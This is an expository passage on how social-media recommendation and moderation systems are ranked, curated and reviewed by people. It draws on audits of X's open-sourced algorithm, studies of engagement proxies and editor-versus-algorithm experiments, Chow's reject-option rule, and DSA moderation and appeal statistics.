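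Some of these gaps would remain even if a company wanted to publish everything. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter couldn't release its trained models or their data in 2023 without violating users' privacy. The data matters more than the code, because two different programs trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one program trained on two different datasets. Narayanan thought the weights were the most important thing Twitter had revealed. Twitter had to publish them separately because they change too often to be part of the code.

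Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined how much a reader can learn from the code alone. They took the 2025 version of Twitter's original repository, about 615,000 lines, and traced each decision in the finished feed back to the code or data behind it, checking that the live system could still reach that code. At 13 points they could trace no further, because the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't released. For example, the repository included all 30 ranking weights, but each had a placeholder value of 0.

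The code also contained 36 references to settings that no longer existed anywhere in the repository. These looked like more settings that X was keeping secret, but they belonged to old code from 2023 that X had left in place. A reader who didn't check would have reported on mechanisms that X had stopped using.

Even complete code doesn't always show what a signal does. In the 2025 version, X's language model Grok can label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. X's engineers noted beside the label that it doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step that uses it. But the system can also record how many posts of each leaning it showed each user. The researchers couldn't tell whether X had turned this on, or what other systems do with the records.

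The August 2026 release, which their audit doesn't cover, filled the largest gap by including the weights. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that people outside the company could run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But the data X supplied for experiments was synthetic, so outsiders still can't find out why a particular user saw a particular post. They also can't check that X runs the code it publishes. The August code included SimClusters, an older component that groups accounts into communities by who follows whom, although helloai had concluded from the May code that it was gone. Either X had brought it back or the May release had left it out.

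### Clicks in place of value

Outsiders with all the code, weights and data would know exactly how the feed maximises its proxy objective, but not whether users are better off. People click on headlines they regret opening and reply to posts they wish they hadn't seen. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is having tests for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. Watch time alone can't show whether a person finished a video out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether it was true.

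A proxy also changes what people post. If replies add a lot to a post's score, some authors will write posts just to get replies. Mick reports that X has responded by labelling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, predicted replies add nothing to the score of a post labelled for reply-fishing. Mick couldn't confirm that this penalty was active, because one last switch isn't in the public code. The May code already contained a similar defence against authors who attach a two-second clip to a text post. The prediction that someone will watch a video adds to the score only if the video reaches a minimum length.

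Facebook had the best-known problem with a proxy. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that a like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. The angry face was one of the emoji reactions, so it earned a post five times as many points as a like.

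Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content, as Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post in 2021. The company lowered the weight of an angry reaction to 4 points in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, with no measurable drop in their activity on Facebook.

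### Comparing the feed with what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested Twitter's proxy against its users' own judgements. In February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its code, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

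Each participant then rated both sets, about twenty tweets in random order. For every tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also judged how partisan each political tweet was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their view of each side. Because the newest-first list came from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, the comparison separates the effect of ranking from the effect of following angry people.

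The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
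| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the first figure would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random tweet from the newest-first feed about 63 times in 100. The last figure would mean that people preferred a political tweet from the ranked feed to one from the newest-first feed only about 45 times in 100. These effects are modest, but they are repeated with every tweet in the feed.

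Readers felt happier with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed a platform wants people to come back in a good mood.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person. From the same twenty or so tweets, they took the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and less partisanship than Twitter's ranked feed, but almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The feed had less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. Giving people what they ask for would therefore make feeds calmer, and perhaps more one-sided. But there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to keep, since there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and the engagement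 algorithm had picked half of them.

The study also covers only one period in early 2023, before X rebuilt its ranking system. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey, and they may have grown tired of rating tweets. Their ratings could also have been partisan, although the results were broadly similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets' content.

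### Does behaviour reveal what people want?

Platforms can reply that what people open, watch and answer is better evidence of what they want than a survey, where they can say anything. Economists call preferences inferred from behavior *revealed preferences*. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, made the related argument in a 2021 essay, *You and the Algorithm*, that users' own choices and actions largely shape their feeds.

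Some evidence supports this view. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's internal experiments, in which people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the newest-first one. Their own participants also slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. If people's behaviour were unrelated to their preferences, the ranked feed should have done no better than the newest-first one.

For political tweets, however, participants' behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences. The third feed makes it less likely that they were giving respectable answers while secretly enjoying the fights. People who wanted to look fair-minded would have rejected tweets that were hostile to the other side, but these participants kept about as many of them as Twitter's algorithm did. They rejected tweets that were hostile to their own side, which we would expect people to dislike and still reply to.

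Another problem with revealed preference is that users' behaviour doesn't establish how much each action should count. Take post B again, with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, and compare it with a post C, with chances of 30% and 1%. Under the 2023 weights, B scores 0.32 and C scores 0.285, so B ranks higher. Under the August 2026 weights, B scores 0.15 and C scores 0.20, so C ranks higher. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases, and the order changes only because X gave replies less weight.

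People tend to follow accounts that the feed has shown them, so over time even the newest-first list comes to reflect the algorithm's earlier choices, a feedback loop that Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

Platforms cannot easily stop relying on users' behaviour, because most users rarely answer surveys or press buttons such as "not interested". Behaviour therefore remains by far the largest source of data. Platforms can make a rare button count for more by giving it a large weight, but for most posts the model has to predict who would press it, largely from what people have clicked on before.

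## Human curation of the data, lists and weights

Most of a recommendation engine's data comes from users' behaviour, but people decide which of that data it trains on, which items it may show and how much each prediction counts. These choices are all curation, because each affects many later decisions without a person examining them one at a time. A moderator who restores a deleted post has reviewed only one decision. If the operator then adds the corrected post to the training data, the moderator's choice also becomes a label and will affect posts the moderator never sees.

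### What curators change

When people label training examples, one label among a million has almost no effect, and random mistakes mostly cancel out, but a shared misunderstanding does much more harm. Suppose everyone who labels mail for a spam filter treats charity appeals as spam. The training program will raise the weights of words that charities use, and the filter will then misfile appeals even from charities whose mail no labeller saw. Checking the weights against the labels won't reveal the error, because the two agree. SpamAssassin's default points carry the same risk, since they depend on mail that a few volunteers sorted by hand.

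An *allow list* names senders or items that a system always lets through, and a *block list* names those it always stops. Each entry is an explicit rule, so a wrong one affects every message from the listed sender but, unlike a wrong label, doesn't affect similar senders. Many operators rely on the same published block lists, so one mistaken entry can shut a sender out of all their inboxes. Entries also go out of date. If a criminal takes over an address on an allow list, the filter lets the scams through.

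*Quality raters* grade a sample of a system's results against written instructions. Search companies use these grades to compare a proposed version of their ranking system with the current one. A single rating usually doesn't change the rated page's position, but together the ratings help the company decide which version all users get. An error in the instructions can therefore affect every later search. If raters follow instructions to prefer long answers, hiring more of them will make the grades more consistent but won't reveal that users wanted short ones.

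When an editor fills a reserved slot, a bad choice reaches every visitor, but it is easy to spot and replace. The editor's influence also depends on whether people use the editor's picks. Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the guides*, analysed a year of listening by 8,639 paying subscribers to the music service Deezer. The largest group, 62% of them, relied heavily on their own searches and playlists, and a typical member got only 4% of plays from playlists made by Deezer's editors.

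Manual *boosting* raises an item's score, and *demotion* lowers it. Suppose a video needs a score of 0.70 to enter someone's feed and has 0.61. A boost of 0.12 lifts it to 0.73 and pushes out the video that had only just qualified, which the curator probably never saw. The same boost changes nothing for a user whose score for the boosted video is 0.40. Changing a hand-set engagement weight has a broader effect, because it can reorder every post in every feed.

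### An editor against an algorithm

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) describes an experiment run from December 2017 to May 2018 on a German news site with over 20 million monthly visitors. The site's editors chose about 80 articles for the homepage and put them in the same order for everyone. On each visit, the site randomly either kept the editors' order or let an algorithm pick the fourth article from everything below the top three. The algorithm used the reader's past clicks and other readers' current clicks to predict which category the reader was most likely to open, then took an article from that category. The article it picked typically moved up ten places.

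The fourth place drew about 27 clicks per 1,000 visits. When the researchers compared visits by the same reader, the algorithm's picks got about 4% more clicks than the editor's, or about one more per 1,000 visits. When they compared all visits, the algorithm's picks got 1.1% fewer clicks, probably because about a fifth of the sample came from people who visited only once. The algorithm had no personal data about these people, and the same-reader comparison excludes them because they have no second visit.

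Readers with up to three earlier visits clicked more on the editor's picks than on the algorithm's. From about five visits, the algorithm's picks got more clicks. The difference reached 18.5% for readers with 50 visits and grew little with further visits.

The algorithm also needed up-to-date personal data. A programmer had fixed the year in the code at 2017, so from 1 January 2018 the algorithm stopped receiving updates about individual readers and kept using data from December. Nobody noticed the bug for six days. While it lasted, the algorithm's picks got 11% fewer clicks than the editor's. The losses grew each day, though they were smaller for readers with a long history.

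Editors also did better when the news was surprising. On days with unexpected turns in Germany's coalition talks, the algorithm's version of the fourth place got fewer clicks on politics articles than the editor's. The same happened with sports articles when German athletes won gold at the Winter Olympics. An algorithm that predicts from past clicks has little data on a new story, but an editor can judge the story's importance by reading it. Experience seems to help with this kind of judgement, as *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023) reports that more experienced editors did better against the algorithm than less experienced ones.

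The algorithm also narrowed what people read. To measure this, the researchers squared each category's share of a reader's clicks and added up the squares. Someone who divides their clicks equally between politics and sport scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and someone who reads only sport scores 1. For clicks on the fourth place, this score was 6% higher under the algorithm. The effect grew as readers returned, and it was stronger for people who had read narrowly before the experiment.

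These results suggest having editors choose for new readers and on unusual days, and having the algorithm choose for regular readers the rest of the time. In the published version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) estimate from the experiment's data that the best combination of the two could raise clicks by up to 13%. The estimate covers only clicks. The algorithm was also choosing from articles that editors had already selected for the homepage, so the experiment can't show how it would have done without their selection.

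### Personalisation within limits that editors set

At the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, editors place the first four articles on the front page and another three or four further down, while software chooses most of the rest. The editors also decide which articles the software may choose from, following rules such as a minimum number of opinion pieces. Journalists give each article a starting news value, which affects its score.

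Until the newspaper began experimenting with personalisation in 2023, an article had the same score for every reader. Half of the score came from popularity, a quarter from recency and a quarter from how often people clicked the article when they saw it on the front page. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, tested a version in which 20% of the score came from each subscriber's predicted interest. Popularity fell to 40%, and recency and click rate fell to 20% each.

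An article with 80 points for popularity, 60 for recency and 40 for its click rate scores 65 for everyone under the old formula. Under the new one, it scores 70 for a subscriber whose predicted interest is 90 and 54 for one whose predicted interest is 10. Staff from the newsroom, product and data teams set these weights by hand. They kept the weight on predicted interest small so that readers wouldn't miss important news outside their usual interests.

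The trial lasted 34 days, from 30 November 2023, and included about 58,000 subscribers who read the paper on their phones. The share of displayed articles that readers opened rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, a relative increase of 14.6%. Most of the increase came from less scrolling, since readers saw 11.7% fewer articles and opened only 1.2% more. Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that people found interesting articles with less effort. That is plausible, because readers were no more likely than before to abandon an article right after opening it. But the trial compared the software with the old formula, so it doesn't show whether the software chose better than an editor would have. Aftenposten kept the personalised version.

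Clicks in the personalised group were spread slightly more evenly across the newspaper's sections, and the group as a whole saw 245 different articles on an average day instead of 142. This result and the German finding could both be true, because the German researchers measured how narrowly each person read, while Holzleitner and colleagues measured the whole group. Aftenposten's figures don't rule out that individual readers read more narrowly. For example, if Ann and Ben each read half politics and half sport, and the software then gives Ann only sport and Ben only politics, the two together read as widely as before, but each of them reads much more narrowly.

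### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

In April 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, started a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, in a friendly tone, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform boosted these videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost added a fixed amount to each video's score and stopped once the user had received one of them.

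In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. In the boosted group, 18.5% received a reminder, a single video of under thirty seconds, against 2.3% of the others. The boosted group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher, but these averages include the large majority who never got a reminder. For people who received one because of the boost, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93%.

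Total use stayed 0.8 to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, when the researchers stopped measuring.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to *forced exploration*, in which an intervention makes a system show people things it would otherwise have left out, and so produces new data about what they like. It would work like this:

1. The system underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos, so it rarely shows any.
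2. The user therefore has few chances to watch one, and the system gets too little evidence to change its recommendations. The researchers call this state an *inaction zone*.
3. The boost puts a celebrity video in the feed, and the user watches it.
4. The system trains on that response and recommends more videos of related kinds.
5. The feed now suits the user better, so the user keeps watching after the boost has ended.

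Several findings fit this explanation. The campaign had no detectable effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on how long people watched live streams, which the boosted ranking doesn't control. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the boosted group's feeds had a larger share of games, anime and sport and a smaller share of cars and books. The categories that gained most were generally those already common in celebrity fans' feeds.

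After the reminders, people became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, with no clear link to celebrities. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been especially large for celebrity-related videos in the feed. Luo and colleagues concede that the reminders may have made people fonder of the platform in general, but live-stream viewing did not change, which counts against this.

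Other findings fit the explanation less well. If the system had uncovered hidden demand for celebrity videos, that category should have gained the most, but its share of recommendations was only 0.6% higher than in the other group over those eight weeks, while the share of games was 3.9% higher. The change should also have been biggest among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues reject habit as the cause because it would only repeat people's old viewing patterns, but people who get used to staying up later may also watch different things at that hour. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the reason for the increase is much less certain.

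### Does curation keep people in charge?

Control over a system's data, lists and weights keeps people in charge of it only if curators can see the effects of their changes, the system does what they intended, and the curators themselves have to answer to someone.

Curators often can't see the effects of their changes without an experiment. On the Chinese platform, users in the boosted group were eight times as likely to get a reminder, so the campaign would have looked like a success if the platform had counted only reminders. The platform needed a comparison group to find that the campaign had increased late-night use, and several more weeks of data to find that the increase lasted. The six-day bug in Germany shows that people can miss a fault even in an experiment they are running. Aftenposten's team did better by measuring variety and popularity as well as clicks and by reviewing the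 results with the newsroom, but it didn't measure how narrowly each subscriber read, so it couldn't see whether that changed.

Curators are more likely to get the result they intended when they control it directly. When an Aftenposten editor puts an article at the top of the page, it appears there. A block list is nearly as predictable, although whoever writes an entry may not know everyone it affects. Boosts, labels and weights only influence a score, and users' responses may then change how the system scores other items. The sleep campaign's boost worked as programmed, but people stayed up later. Aftenposten's new weight, however, seems to have had roughly the effect its team wanted.

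When people stop trusting human curators, a company may have an algorithm choose instead, as Facebook did with its Trending list of popular news topics. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2016), journalists had curated the list since 2014, and in 2016 Gizmodo reported that they routinely suppressed conservative topics. Users couldn't check this because the list didn't show what the editors had rejected. On 26 August Facebook announced that an algorithm would select the topics. It also laid off the 26 copyeditors and curators who had run the list, according to Sophos News (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook kept some people to remove topics that weren't about real news events, such as "#lunch", which people discuss every day at lunchtime.

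Within three days, Trending was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the story stayed up for several hours and that Facebook apologised. That autumn, Fortune (2016) reported that Trending had also featured a story from a 9/11 hoax site. Taking a story off the list didn't stop it spreading elsewhere on Facebook. Poynter (2016) found that a nearly identical Kelly story, posted by a page on 10 September, drew 13,000 reactions.

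These failures don't prove that the old team would have caught the hoaxes. A fair comparison would need a count of false stories from before and after the change. But removing the editors didn't resolve the complaint about bias. Someone at Facebook still had to decide what the algorithm would count as a trend, and users couldn't inspect that choice, just as they couldn't inspect the editors' rejections.

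TikTok's curators were even harder to hold to account, because most users didn't know they existed. In 2023 Forbes reported that staff could "heat" a video, which meant pushing it into people's feeds until it reached a certain number of views. Gizmodo's *Behind the Scenes, TikTok Employees Are Pulling the Strings of Virality* relays that an internal policy allowed heating to attract influencers, spread important information or promote relevant videos that the algorithm had missed. TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* reports that even contractors helped decide what to promote. Some employees broke company policy by heating their own accounts or those of their spouses, and one account gained more than 3 million views this way.

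According to an internal document, heated (promoted) videos accounted for 1 to 2% of daily views. TikTok told Gizmodo that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in its feeds. Both figures could be right, because one counts views and the other counts videos. If they describe the same feeds, the average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. TikTok also said only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve videos for promotion there.

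The US Justice Department cited heating in a court brief in July 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department says TikTok collected U.S. user views on issues like abortion* (2024). It argued that China's government could direct the company to manipulate the feed covertly, and that heating made this more than a theoretical concern. The abuses Forbes described were for personal gain, so they aren't evidence of political manipulation. But heated videos carried no label, so viewers couldn't tell whether an employee had pushed a video or the algorithm had picked it.

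## Which decisions reach a human reviewer

Curation affects many decisions at once, but a wrongly removed post usually stays down until someone reviews that post. A case usually reaches a human reviewer because the system's confidence is low, the stakes are high, someone appeals, or the operator picked it at random for an audit.

### Four routes to a person

Operators often send reviewers the cases with scores in the middle of the range. A platform might automatically remove posts that score above 0.9, leave up those below 0.2 and have people judge the rest. Reviewers then see the posts that, judging by their scores, are most likely to be misclassified, but they never see the errors among posts with very high or very low scores. The letter that Graham's spam filter misfiled because it was all in capitals probably scored close to 1, so a reviewer who saw only mid-range cases would not have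 found it.

Operators can also name kinds of decision that a person must make whatever the score. Meta (2026) gives appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement as examples. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company's most specialised reviewers also handle highly sensitive posts related to activism and journalism. This can catch errors that the software scored with high confidence, but only in the categories that somebody thought to list. For example, a bakery may lose a week's trade if a platform removes the post announcing its opening, but the platform would treat this as an ordinary removal.

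An appeal can bring a decision to a reviewer whatever score the system gave, and the person who appeals often knows something the system doesn't. But people can't appeal a decision they never learn about. A hospital doesn't know that its letter went to a patient's spam folder, and an author whose post the ranking system demoted may conclude that nobody liked it. Some decisions can't be appealed, such as those Meta makes in cases of "extreme safety concerns", according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Appeals by people who post also find only false positives, because a scammer whose advert stays up has no reason to complain. Someone else has to report the advert, and perhaps nobody will in a private group whose members all like what they see.

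A random audit includes decisions that nobody doubted or disputed, and it is the only one of these routes that gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. It is poor at detecting rare errors. If an operator audits 1,000 of a million daily decisions, a fault that affects 100 decisions a day will appear in the sample about once every ten days and will look like an isolated mistake. Sampling more heavily from small groups, such as speakers of one language, helps if the operator knows which groups the errors are likely to affect.

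An audit's results also depend on who labels the sample. Meta estimates how common violating content is by having samples labelled, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a measured rise in violent content on Facebook to better training for the labellers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March 2026 that the company would use AI to help with this measurement. That could allow larger samples, but if the model that labels the sample makes the same mistakes as the model that made the decisions, the audit won't detect them.

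### When a review is worth its cost

When a machine declines to decide a case and passes it on, engineers call this the *reject option*. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out the rule for using it in papers from 1957 and 1970. The system should send a case to a person when even the better automatic action has a higher expected loss than a review.

The derivation adds a third option to the calculation behind a spam threshold. Take a post that breaks the rules with probability *p*. Let leaving up a bad post cost 1 unit, removing a harmless one cost *c*, and a review cost *r*. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The average costs are:

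- leave the post up: *p*
- remove it: (1 − *p*) × *c*
- send it to a person: *r*

A review is the cheapest option when *r* is smaller than both of the other costs, which means

*r* < *p* < 1 − *r* ÷ *c*.

With *c* = 2 and *r* = 0.2, people should judge the posts with *p* between 0.2 and 0.9. For a post at 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 from leaving it up, 0.8 from removing it and only 0.2 from reviewing it. For a post at 0.95, automatic removal has an expected loss of only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The machine should remove it, even though one in twenty such posts is harmless, because the loss from reviewing all twenty would exceed the loss from the one mistake. If the loss from a review were more than 0.67, no post would be worth reviewing, because the expected loss from the better automatic action is never higher than 0.67, which it reaches at *p* = 2/3.

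Higher stakes widen the band of cases sent to a reviewer. If the post might be a credible threat and leaving it up would do 10 units of harm instead of 1, the band starts at 0.02. Applying the rule is therefore roughly equivalent to sending all high-stakes cases to a person, though operators tend to make that an explicit rule.

The rule works only if the scores match real frequencies, a property called *calibration*. Suppose only 70% of the posts that score 0.95 really break the rules. The expected loss from removing one is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, three times that of a review, but the system calculates 0.1 and removes the post without review. Graham's formula pushed most scores too close to 0 or 1, so it would have sent reviewers too few cases. Scores can also match the frequencies overall and still be badly wrong for one language. An operator can't know whether the system sends reviewers enough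 cases without having people label a random sample of posts at each score, including the very high and very low ones.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *Learning to defer*, a version of the method, accounts for this by training on reviewers' past decisions together with the correct answers. For the post at 0.6, a reviewer who gets 10% of cases wrong in either direction adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.14. This brings the expected loss from a review to 0.34, still less than the 0.6 from leaving the post up. If the reviewer reads the post's language poorly and the error rate is 40%, the total rises to 0.76, and the system should leave the post up without a review. The system should therefore send cases where a person is likely to do better than the machine, which aren't always those where the machine's prediction is least certain. The method needs reliable correct answers to learn from,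 and its estimates go out of date when the reviewers or their instructions change.

### How many reviewers a band needs

Suppose a platform makes one million decisions a day and 2% of them fall in the uncertain band. Reviewing those 20,000 cases at one minute each takes about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. If each reviewer works five days a week, the platform needs 59 reviewers to cover those shifts every day, before allowing for holidays, illness or breaks. Checking all one million decisions would take more than 2,000 shifts a day.

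If the band doubles to 4%, perhaps because a new kind of scam gets borderline scores, reviewers receive 40,000 cases a day, which take 667 hours, or 84 shifts. An operator that still has only 42 shifts can halve the time per case to thirty seconds, let the queue grow by nearly 20,000 cases a day, or narrow the band until its staff can keep up. Narrowing the band has the same effect as raising *r* in Chow's rule, so the number of reviewers ends up determining which mistakes the operator treats as worth preventing.

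The other 980,000 decisions don't reach a reviewer through this route. If 1% of them are wrong, only an appeal, a high-stakes rule or an audit could catch those 9,800 errors a day.

### How much people still review

The best figures come from social media moderation, partly because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish them. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) relays that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and that automated systems took down 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

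The remaining 5.9% comes to about 6.1 million removals, or about nine per moderator per day. At a minute each, these would take nine minutes, so moderators must spend most of their time on other work, presumably appeals and posts they decide to leave up. The 94.1% is therefore the automated share of removals, not of all decisions. Decisions to leave a post up are far more common. Worldwide, TikTok's removals in the last quarter of 2025 amounted to about 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

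Platforms report fairly low error rates. Social Media Today quotes TikTok's figure that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation systems in the first half of that year, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. At the 97.6% rate, the roughly 98 million automated removals in the first half of 2026 would include more than two million mistakes.

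TikTok also reinstated 8.4 million (4.8%) of the 175.3 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. That is twice the 2.4% error rate implied by the 97.6% figure, though it covers more countries and includes decisions made by people as well as by software. The true share of wrong removals was probably higher, because the 4.8% excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts its *enforcement precision*, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts mistakes at fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of removals and the second is a share of all content. If a platform removes 900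 of 100,000 posts and 90 of those removals are wrong, the error rate is 10% of removals but only 0.09% of posts. Someone whose post was removed will care more about the 10%. Neither of Meta's figures includes bad posts that it left up.

A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called "a very brief period".

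### What successful appeals show

Many appeals succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can also go to an independent out-of-court body, whose rulings aren't binding. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

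According to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court dispute body, began with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, a review body that Meta created and funded. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Its staff could examine the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

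| Figure | Share wrong or reversed | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok in the EU, second half of 2025 | 2.4% | Automated enforcement decisions |
| Facebook, mid-2026 | About 9% | Removals |
| Platforms in the EU, first two years of the DSA | 30% | Decisions that users appealed to the platform |
| Out-of-court bodies, first half of 2025 | 52% | Closed disputes |
| Appeals Centre Europe, year to March 2026 | 59% | Disputes in which staff saw the content |

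The 30% is the share of appealed decisions that were reversed, and the share of all decisions that are wrong can be quite different. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of the 100 wronged authors appeal, and so do 70 of the 900 whose posts did break the rules. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, 30 of the 100 appeals succeed. The reversal rate is then 30%, but the error rate is 10%, and 70 wrongly removed posts stay down.

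Now suppose 400 of the 1,000 removals were wrong, but still only 30 of those authors appealed, along with 70 of the other 600. The reversal rate is again 30%, although the platform made four times as many mistakes. To estimate errors from reversals, an outsider would need to know how often people appeal wrongful removals and how often they appeal correct ones. Appeal statistics don't include those rates, but a random audit can estimate the number of errors without them.

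Out-of-court disputes are an even more selective sample. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of platforms' decisions to leave content up and 52% of their decisions to remove it. But three organisations that campaign against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 cases its staff examined about content left up, and they have good reason to choose clear violations.

Reversals can still show where a system is failing. One of the three organisations, digiQ, submitted mostly hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms hadn't assessed at all. Appeals Centre Europe sided with digiQ in 84% of the cases the centre's staff could examine. In disputes about restricted goods and services, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave content up. For fraud and scams, it overturned 36 of 45 decisions to leave content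 up. The samples are small, but they suggest that platforms are too strict about restricted goods and services and too lenient about fraud and scams.

A case can also reach a reviewer without the evidence needed to judge it. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. When a platform sends nothing, the centre may decide for the user by default. It made 7,378 such decisions in the year, more than twice as many as it made after seeing the content. Including these would raise the centre's reversal rate from 59% to 88%, though a default decision is not evidence that the platform was wrong.

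A user who wins may not get anything either. In the three organisations' cases, the centre knew of only a handful in which the platform had followed its recommendation. The centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's own mechanisms for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions fall short of the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

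### Meta's changes in 2025 and 2026

Meta has changed both ends of the uncertain band. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would wait for someone to report lesser ones. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying the filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

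Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes changes to the company's automated moderation. Meta looked for systems that made too many mistakes and turned them off while engineers worked on them. It raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. If a threshold rises from, say, 0.90 to 0.97, posts that score between the two no longer get an automatic decision. They either go to reviewers or stay up until someone complains.

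Meta estimated that these steps halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Violating content remained about as common in most categories. On Facebook, however, bullying rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in March and the rise in violent content partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

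Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better test than the number of mistakes, which would halve if a platform removed half as many posts with the same precision. Meta thought that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 might have been wrong, and by the third quarter of 2025 the figure was about one in ten. That suggests some improvement, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the December estimate was rough, covered a period before the changes and left out large spam attacks.

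Meta began using large language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations. But if a model is confidently wrong about a harmful post, the post leaves the queue before a reviewer sees it.

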